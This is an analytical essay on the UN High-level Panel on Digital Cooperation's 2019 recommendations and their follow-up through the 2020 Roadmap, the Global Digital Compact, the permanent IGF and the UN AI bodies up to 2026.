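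The Panel also doesn't say what counts as an explanation. A bank that refuses a loan could describe how its software works in general, name the factors that counted most against the applicant, or say what would have changed the result. A general description is of little use to someone who wants to appeal. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has been more specific. Under the transparency principle in its *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, those who develop or use AI should provide plain information on the sources of data where this is feasible and useful. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, went further in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. According to its *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation has to enable the person to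 understand and challenge the decision.

The Panel came close to this test in Chapter 3, where it wanted people to have a "meaningful opportunity to appeal", but it left appeals out of 3C. It also didn't say whether anyone should use a very accurate system that nobody can explain. This may be the hardest practical question about 3C, since a strict answer could rule out useful medical software and a lax one would make the requirement nearly meaningless.

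The Panel also leaves open who should be accountable. Chapter 3 lists the people who might be liable: those who developed the system, those who chose its training data and those who decided to use it. The Panel does not choose between them or explain how they might share the liability.

The last demand is that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines". It applies most clearly to lethal autonomous weapons, which the Panel describes as machines that can select targets and kill by themselves. In Chapter 3, the Panel supports Guterres's call for a ban. Guterres had told a technology conference in Lisbon that such weapons were "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and that international law should ban them (United Nations, 2018). He repeated this to government experts in Geneva in March 2019, in a message published as the United Nations' *Machines Capable of Taking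 Lives without Human Involvement Are Unacceptable*. He added that he knew of no state or armed force in favour of fully autonomous weapons. Some of the experts wanted new law, and others preferred political measures and guidelines.

The Panel's support for a ban does not appear in 3C, which mentions neither weapons nor a treaty. A government could accept 3C as a principle and still oppose new law. The principle could also apply beyond weapons, to self-driving cars or to software that ranks emergency patients. The Panel does not define delegation, so it is unclear whether an officer who approves a machine's choice of target within seconds has made the decision. States had still not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons in 2025, according to Scoop's *‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant’*, and Common Dreams, a news site, reported that Guterres was still calling for a ban in 2026.

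### The Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security

Recommendation 4 responds to cyber-attacks growing faster than cooperation against them. Nearly 60 states were known to be developing offensive capabilities. Victims often can't prove where an attack came from, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible.

Governments had already agreed on some rules. In 2013 a UN group of government experts concluded that international law applies to cyberspace, and in 2015 another such group proposed 11 voluntary norms for states. But companies write most of the software and run many of the networks, and they had their own initiatives. The Paris Call, launched in 2018, brought together 65 countries, 334 companies, and 138 universities and non-profit organisations, but the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India had not joined.

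The Panel proposed a Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security to connect these efforts and help put the 2015 norms into practice. Signatories could also promise to make software development stricter, strengthen authentication, and help the public recognise misinformation and protect their devices. In Chapter 3, the Panel added that the Commitment should be coordinated with efforts to assist victims of attacks.

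Involving companies makes sense, because governments can't fix insecure products by themselves. However, the Panel does not explain why states that stayed out of the Paris Call would join another voluntary agreement. In Chapter 3, the Panel wanted penalties for violations, but Recommendation 4 includes none.

### Six gaps in global cooperation

The fifth group is about the bodies and procedures through which countries and others could pursue the earlier recommendations. The Panel identified six gaps in the existing arrangements:

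1. Digital issues are low on many political agendas. No Secretary-General had opened the IGF in person until 2018.
2. Technical and standard-setting bodies often include too few people from small and developing countries and from marginalised groups. Those who are invited may lack the means to take part effectively.
3. Many mechanisms overlap and there is no simple entry point, which is especially hard on anyone with a small budget.
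4. Digital issues cut across the responsibilities of separate institutions.
5. Policymakers lack reliable data and evidence.
6. Governments, companies and civil society don't trust one another enough.

The Panel illustrates the fifth gap with estimates of the AI market in 2025 that range from $60 billion to $17 trillion. The upper figure seems to be a mistake, because the title of the source cited for it gives $169.4 billion. If so, the two estimates differ much less than the Panel thought.

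### Three models for global cooperation

The Panel sketched three models that might fill these gaps, each in about a page. Two members had presented early versions in Geneva in April 2019, where participants asked how the models would improve on what already existed and who would pay for them, according to Digital Watch's *Road-testing governance models with the Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019). Cross-border mobile money, for which the Panel wanted common standards, is a useful example for comparing the models.

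The IGF Plus would add new units to the existing forum. An Advisory Group, appointed by the Secretary-General on the advice of governments and other stakeholders, would prepare the annual meetings and choose the main topics. A Cooperation Accelerator would look for points of agreement among existing coalitions and bring new ones together. An Observatory and Help Desk would follow trends, coordinate training and direct requests for help to the right organisation.

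The fourth unit, the Policy Incubator, is the most ambitious. If, for example, a finance ministry reported that no rules covered mobile payments between two countries, the incubator's members would first check whether existing rules could be applied. If not, they would form a group of interested governments, companies and civil society organisations to draft a proposal and pass it to bodies with the power to adopt it. Later they would collect feedback on how the rules worked. The Panel saw the incubator as the missing link between forums that discuss problems and institutions that can solve them.

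A trust fund would pay for the IGF Plus, and a secretariat linked to the Secretary-General's office would support it. DiploFoundation, a training organisation that Kurbalija founded, considered this the most mature of the models because the IGF's 2005 mandate already allowed it. Many details were missing. For example, William Drake of Columbia Business School noted in CircleID's *Considerations on the High-Level Panel’s “Internet Governance Forum Plus” Model* (2019) that the Panel had not explained how the Accelerator's members would be selected.

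The distributed co-governance architecture would extend the way engineers develop internet standards to broader economic and social issues. For example, phone companies, regulators and consumer groups could form a "digital cooperation network" on mobile money without anyone's permission and design a standard within a limited time. A permanent support platform would provide facilities and help them find participants, but would not interfere with their membership or results. A "network of networks" would loosely coordinate this work, hold an annual forum and run an exchange where others could find the finished norms. A central bank could then adopt the standard, or a parliament could make it law.

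The third model, the digital commons architecture, draws on the way countries govern the sea and outer space. Participants would agree on a set of issues, and each issue would have a "track" run by a lead organisation, such as a UN agency or an industry or academic consortium. A track on mobile money, for example, would consist of working groups that try out solutions and report on them at an annual meeting, where participants would turn the lessons into guidance. The Panel suggested early tracks on AI in farming and health, and on a global ethics certificate for new technology, which could have supported the audits in 3C. A small UN secretariat would coordinate the tracks. Funding would come from voluntary contributions and perhaps company membership fees, and a trust fund would help civil society and the least developed countries take part.

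Governments, companies, civil society, academics and technical experts could take part in all three models. The Panel also writes that all three include trust funds and a light coordinating role for the UN, but its description of distributed co-governance mentions neither. The Internet Governance Forum's summary of the models likewise lists funding only for the other two.

None of the three models would produce binding rules, because law-making is for governments and the Panel had to leave existing powers alone. The Panel also thought voluntary standards should not have to wait for slow negotiations over binding ones. The comparison with the sea is limited because countries govern the sea partly through a binding treaty, whereas a norm from any of these models would matter only if governments or companies chose to adopt it.

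### The consultation, the envoy and the "systems" approach

In Recommendation 5A, the Panel asked the Secretary-General to consult widely on the three models, which participants could also combine. The first result would be a Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation to mark the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020. It would set out shared values and objectives for digital cooperation as a whole, whereas the commitment in Recommendation 4 covers only trust and security. The Panel wanted consultations in every member state, inspired by those that had helped shape the SDGs, which was ambitious given that little more than a year remained.

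Recommendation 5A also mentions a technology envoy, a post the Panel understood the Secretary-General might create. The *UN Secretary-General’s Strategy on New Technologies* (2018) had already raised that possibility, to help the UN deal with the technology industry. The Panel imagined a much larger job, in which the envoy could warn of future problems, advise the Secretary-General, support compliance with agreed norms and coordinate the digital work of UN agencies, which often duplicated one another's projects. The Panel said nothing about the envoy's budget or authority over those agencies.

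Recommendation 5B supports a "systems" approach to regulation. Competition authorities, consumer protection agencies and other public bodies would work together, and with companies and citizens, to spot problems early and weigh the trade-offs. Where possible, they would test new rules on a small scale first. One method is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets companies try out a product under supervision before deciding on general rules. More than 20 jurisdictions were using or exploring sandboxes by early 2018.

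Small trials can reveal unintended consequences before a rule affects everyone, but they require regulators who can judge the results for themselves. The Panel had heard that many could not. Without the training proposed in Recommendation 2, they might have to rely on the companies they regulate.

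## How the recommendations were received and what was done about them, 2019 to 2026

The European Union welcomed the report at the General Assembly's briefing on launch day and looked forward to further consultations, according to a notice from its diplomatic service, the EEAS, titled *International cooperation and norms crucial for fair and safe digital future* (2019). A German government commissioner wrote in the volume by Kleinwächter and colleagues that Germany supported the findings and would work for the IGF Plus, the Panel's design for an enlarged IGF. The UK Government backed affordable access and more work on digital public goods. General approval was easy to give, but disagreements appeared once the UN asked about individual recommendations.

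A UN follow-up team wrote to more than 400 organisations and others in 2019 and received written feedback from more than 80. Its summary, the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, refers to 12 recommendations, although the report has 11. The team found broad support for access, inclusion and help desks. It reported that "larger countries", which it did not name, resisted Recommendations 4 and 5, on security and on the structure of global cooperation. Some critics feared an international system would damage the internet's free-market character. Others thought international standards on content would help governments that wanted more censorship.

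Many smaller states wanted the UN to carry out these two recommendations, but they were unwilling to oppose a major power, no matter how many other small states agreed with them. The countries with the most to gain from cooperation could not make the others take part, which is roughly what one would expect if digital dependence is unequal.

European respondents were less enthusiastic about help desks than the UN's summary suggests. Carvell (2019), who summarised their comments for EuroDIG, found that a majority doubted the need for a new network because the African Union, the World Health Organization and others already ran similar services. Most respondents, including a majority of the national governments that replied, also opposed the Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security because they thought it would duplicate the Paris Call and the work of the UN's own expert groups. The best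 answer came from respondents who agreed that many initiatives already existed but wanted somebody to compare them and coordinate their results, which a stronger IGF could do without a new agreement.

On AI, Europeans supported ethical guidelines but asked the UN not to pre-empt existing work with detailed proposals on audits and certification. But the UN team also heard a concern that developers were testing risky systems on vulnerable people in poorer countries, and waiting for best practice to emerge would do little to help them.

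### Arguments over the IGF Plus

The IGF Plus was the most popular of the three models, and the Europeans in Carvell's summary expressed no support for the other two. RIPE NCC (2019), which helps manage the internet's infrastructure in Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, admitted that the existing forum had not met everyone's needs. It still thought building on a proven model offered the best chance of success. It asked for firm financial commitments and for a formal way to pass ideas from national and regional forums to the global one.

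APC also preferred the IGF Plus but doubted that anyone would pay for it. Its *Response to the report of the UN Secretary General’s High Level Panel* (2019) called voluntary funding "woefully insufficient" even for the existing forum. It added that the IGF's working groups already did part of what the new units were meant to do.

Two answers to the funding problem came up that year. Germany promised $1 million at the IGF's Berlin meeting in November, according to Digital Watch's *Internet governance and digital cooperation* (2019). An adviser in Cuba's communications ministry suggested taxing companies that make money from personal data, shared content and the common words used in domain names (Fernández González, in *Comments posted in the IGF website by Juan Alfonso Fernández González*). A tax would provide steadier funding than donations, but governments would first have to agree on it,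 and they had already failed to agree on much smaller measures.

The Internet Society (2019) worried instead about the Panel's claim that the IGF Plus would have both multi-stakeholder and multilateral legitimacy. It thought a forum trying to be both might do neither well. It wanted the IGF to produce more tangible results and direct issues to the right bodies, but never to become a place for negotiation. The Panel's design partly addresses this concern by leaving binding decisions to other bodies.

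APC, however, thought that governments would attend more consistently only if the forum had a clearer role in developing policy. The dilemma is that officials have little reason to attend a forum without influence, but the more influence it has, the more they will want to negotiate over its texts.

William Drake, writing in CircleID, doubted that regulators would welcome an IGF group that offered to fill gaps in their rules. A UN working group had spent years arguing over whether such gaps existed and ended without agreement. His objection is weaker where the responsible authority asks for help, as the Panel's design allows. Drake also warned against expanding the IGF to cover everything digital, because AI or robotics might need different forms of cooperation, or none.

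### The Roadmap of June 2020

After the written feedback, the UN held eight round tables at which governments and other "champions" led discussion of the recommendations. Germany and the United Arab Emirates led on Recommendation 5. Guterres then issued his own plan, the United Nations' *Road map for Digital Cooperation* (2020), on 11 June 2020. He presented it as a response to the Panel's report and went through the recommendations in order, but he did not accept all of them as they stood.

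| Recommendation | What Guterres did with it in the Roadmap |
|---|---|
| 1A, access | Kept the 2030 date, widened the aim from every adult to every person, and promised work on finance and on a definition of affordability |
| 1B, digital public goods | Welcomed the new Digital Public Goods Alliance |
| 1C and 1D, inclusion | Promised an informal coalition and supported annual scorecards |
| 2, help desks | Replaced them with a network to direct requests to existing providers, and a joint training facility under two UN agencies |
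| 3A, human rights review | Replaced it with guidance on checking new technologies for human rights risks |
| 3B, social media | Called on technology leaders to acknowledge privacy and other rights publicly and take specific action |
| 3C, AI | Repeated the rule on life and death decisions and promised an advisory body, but left out explainable decisions and required no audits |
| 4, trust and security | Reduced it to a possible statement by member states |
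| 5A, global cooperation | Promised an envoy and changes to the IGF, continued talks on the three models, and left out the Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation |
| 5B, "systems" approach | Announced no specific action |

Some of the changes were improvements. The Panel had given no test of affordability. Guterres offered one as an example, though he did not adopt it, under which a gigabyte of mobile data should cost no more than 2% of average monthly income. He also cited an estimate that universal, affordable and good-quality access in Africa alone could cost as much as $100 billion.

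The Digital Public Goods Alliance is the clearest case of an organisation outside the UN Secretariat doing what the Panel had proposed. Guterres described it as "responding directly" to the lack of a single "go to" platform, which the Panel had identified as a problem. A separate project, the Global Data Access Framework, was to develop ways of sharing data. Splitting the work made sense because pooled data carries extra privacy risks.

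The Panel had wanted companies and governments to shape the commitment in Recommendation 4 together. Guterres instead proposed that member states adopt a statement first and that companies and civil society endorse it afterwards, and he promised only to explore "whether and how" to proceed. He also ruled out duplicating the UN expert groups. The risk of duplication had been the main European complaint, but he did not say that the complaint had changed his mind.

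Guterres was more concerned with who took part in discussions of AI than with how AI systems work. More than 160 sets of AI principles already existed, and developing countries were largely absent from the main forums. An advisory body could help with both problems, but it would only exchange views on standards and compliance, so nobody was assigned to create the audits the Panel wanted.

### The envoy and the IGF's Leadership Panel

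Guterres had planned to appoint a technology envoy in 2021. Maria Francesca Spatolisano, a UN assistant secretary-general, was running the envoy's office as officer in charge in February 2021. She was still doing so in January 2022, when civil society groups wrote to Guterres about how he should make the appointment (APC's *Civil Society Stakeholders’ Position Paper on the modalities for the appointment* (2022)). Later that year he chose Amandeep Singh Gill, who had co-led the Panel's secretariat.

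By 2025 Gill was also under-secretary-general for digital and emerging technologies, according to Digital Watch's *IGF Leadership Panel Event*, and the envoy's office had become the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The UN was already considering an envoy before the report, so a speaker at another meeting covered by Digital Watch gave the Panel slightly too much credit by tracing the envoy's office to it through the Roadmap.

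The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) also changed, but not quite as the Panel had imagined. Guterres's list of reforms in the United Nations Roadmap left out the Panel's Policy Incubator, Cooperation Accelerator and Observatory. By 2021 the IGF had added a parliamentary track, two policy networks and a better way of recording its results. The most disputed reform was a "strategic and empowered" high-level body that would carry the forum's ideas to institutions that could act on them.

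In March 2021 the Just Net Coalition, a civil society network, and 15 other organisations asked Guterres to abandon this body. Their open letter, in Brave New Europe's *Civil Society Groups Oppose Plans for a Big Tech Dominated Body*, is the most direct criticism of multi-stakeholder governance in the whole process. They accepted the multi-stakeholder approach for discussion but not for policy, because companies would sit as the equals of governments and help write the rules meant to restrain companies. They were also alarmed that the main proposal linked seats on the body to financial support. They argued that the UN summit that created the IGF had given policy-making to a separate process led by governments. More than 170 groups eventually signed, according to IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans for a Big Tech*.

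UN officials had already answered part of this in February, at a meeting summarised in the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Consultation on the Proposed Multi-Stakeholder High-Level Body* (2021). Yu Ping Chan of the envoy's office said the body would belong to the IGF and not replace its existing advisory group. Supporters at the meeting thought it could connect the forum's discussions with decisions made elsewhere. Civil society was also divided, since APC published a letter from another coalition that supported the Roadmap.

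The strongest reply to the Just Net Coalition is that the body could forward proposals but not adopt them. The coalition's own alternative had also made little progress, because two UN working groups had failed to agree on how a government-led process should operate between 2014 and 2018. But neither point addresses the concern about funding, since a company that pays for a seat gets a say in which proposals move forward, even if governments make the final decision.

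Guterres went ahead with the body, which began work in 2022 as the IGF Leadership Panel, alongside the older advisory group. In *IGF 2025* (Internet Governance Forum, 2025), a transcript from that year's meeting, the head of the forum's secretariat credits the Roadmap for the panel, so the 2019 report's influence on it was indirect.

### The Global Digital Compact

The Panel hoped for a Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation by the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020. Member states made a pledge on digital cooperation that year. Guterres proposed a fuller text, the Global Digital Compact, in 2021, and the General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future.

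More than ten states had objected to drafts of the Compact before its adoption, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, and Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, according to figures reported by the Russian news agency TASS. It then adopted the texts without a further vote.

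The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is close in scope to the statement the Panel had in mind. In it, governments set out "objectives, principles, commitments and actions" on access, the digital economy, online safety and human rights, data, and AI. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* traces the Compact's roots to both the 2019 report and the Roadmap. The more immediate origins were the 2020 pledge and Guterres's 2021 proposal, so it is fairer to call the report an early source of the Compact than its cause.

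The Compact differs from the Panel's report in two large ways. First, it applies only to the "non-military domain". This excludes both autonomous weapons, the clearest application of the Panel's rule on life and death decisions, and military cyber operations, which were part of the reason for Recommendation 4. Second, governments negotiated the text themselves. The UN consulted companies, civil society and others, but the Panel had wanted these groups to help write it.

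In an open letter circulated in the name of the IETF, a group that develops internet standards, engineers complained that people outside government had only "weak ways to participate". They warned that governments might produce a text with little connection to how the internet works.

Russia dissociated itself from the Compact for the opposite reason. Its Permanent Mission to the UN said that some of the wording undermined the "intergovernmental nature of the United Nations". In a 2026 submission to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, Russia argued that states protect their citizens' rights and have the main role in security, so their responsibilities should be clearly defined. It considered the ITU, where governments make the decisions, the best forum.

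Russia is right that only states can make and enforce law, but the Panel had never disputed that. Esfandiari (2025), in *RCC Pushes for State-Led Internet Governance Ahead of WSIS+20 Review*, gave the best reply to a similar proposal from a regional body. She accepted that concerns about sovereignty were legitimate but warned against using them as a pretext for authoritarian control. If only governments decide, people censored by their own government have no way to take part in the discussion except through that government.

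Human rights groups also had reasons to be disappointed with the Global Digital Compact. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, negotiators made the text vaguer with each revision, reduced the role planned for the UN's human rights office, and left out explicit limits on mass surveillance by states. The office's smaller role matters for Recommendation 3A because the office had been the natural place to work out how existing rights apply to new technology.

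### A permanent IGF

The IGF had always depended on temporary mandates. On 17 December 2025, the General Assembly finished its 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, from which the forum grew. Governments used the review to make the IGF permanent, as CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports. They agreed by consensus, despite some disputes over procedure and substance, and set the next high-level review for 2035, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*.

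The decision to give the IGF a permanent mandate gave supporters of the IGF Plus much of the stability they wanted, but it did not establish the IGF Plus, and the Panel had not made permanence part of its design. IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20* lists several sources for the outcome, including the SDGs and the Pact for the Future, but not the 2019 report. A permanent mandate also does not guarantee funding, which was APC's main concern.

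The decision also did not settle the argument over the role of governments. The RCC, a group of communications authorities from Russia and neighbouring countries, reported that the outcome favoured a multilateral approach to internet governance. Many supporters of the multi-stakeholder approach celebrated the same document for making the IGF permanent.

The number of parallel UN processes had also become a problem. According to the ITU, governments asked UN agencies to prepare a joint plan in 2026 for the summit's follow-up and the Compact, to avoid duplication. The Panel had complained of similar overlaps in 2019. Governments also plan a high-level review of the Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

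### The UN's two AI bodies

In 2023, Guterres created the AI advisory body promised in the Roadmap. The Compact then included plans for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it, and the UN launched both in 2025, according to Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025).

The 2019 report mentions neither the scientific panel nor the dialogue. The scientific panel fits the report's call for better evidence, and the dialogue fits its call for governments and others to discuss AI together. But the two bodies exist to assess evidence and exchange views, and neither carries out the audits that Recommendation 3C calls for.

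The earlier disputes over membership returned during the negotiations. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), written in April with other groups, criticised a draft as too centred on governments. The groups feared that a planned advisory committee could weaken the scientists' findings, and that few experts would work unpaid for a panel without real independence. Governments might reply that they are more likely to use findings from a process they helped to shape, which would justify letting them choose the panel's questions but hardly letting them edit its findings.

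The Global Digital Justice Forum was more worried about companies. It wanted people with industry backing to be kept off the scientific panel and consulted separately, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. This would reduce conflicts of interest, but it might also exclude some of the people who know the most advanced systems best.

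### People still offline

Recommendation 1A has the firmest deadline in the report. In the United Nations Roadmap, Guterres put the number of people without internet access at 3.6 billion. By the time of the Compact it was about 2.6 billion, according to Our Future Agenda's *Download on the Global Digital Compact*. Digital Watch reported that speakers at the General Assembly in December 2025 said 2.2 billion people lacked meaningful access.

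If these figures are comparable, about 1.4 billion people came online in roughly six years, or about 230 million a year. Connecting the remaining 2.2 billion by the end of 2030 would take about 440 million a year, nearly twice the earlier pace. Connecting them will probably also be harder, because the least profitable places tend to be connected last.

These numbers only roughly measure progress toward the Panel's target. They include children, while the Panel's target covers adults, and people may stay offline for reasons other than price. Countries reported in 2020 that 93% of people lived within reach of mobile broadband, yet little more than half used the internet. The numbers also leave out the financial and health services in Recommendation 1A.

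It is even less clear how much of the progress is due to the report. Internet use in developing countries was growing long before 2019, and phone companies and governments would have kept building networks without it.
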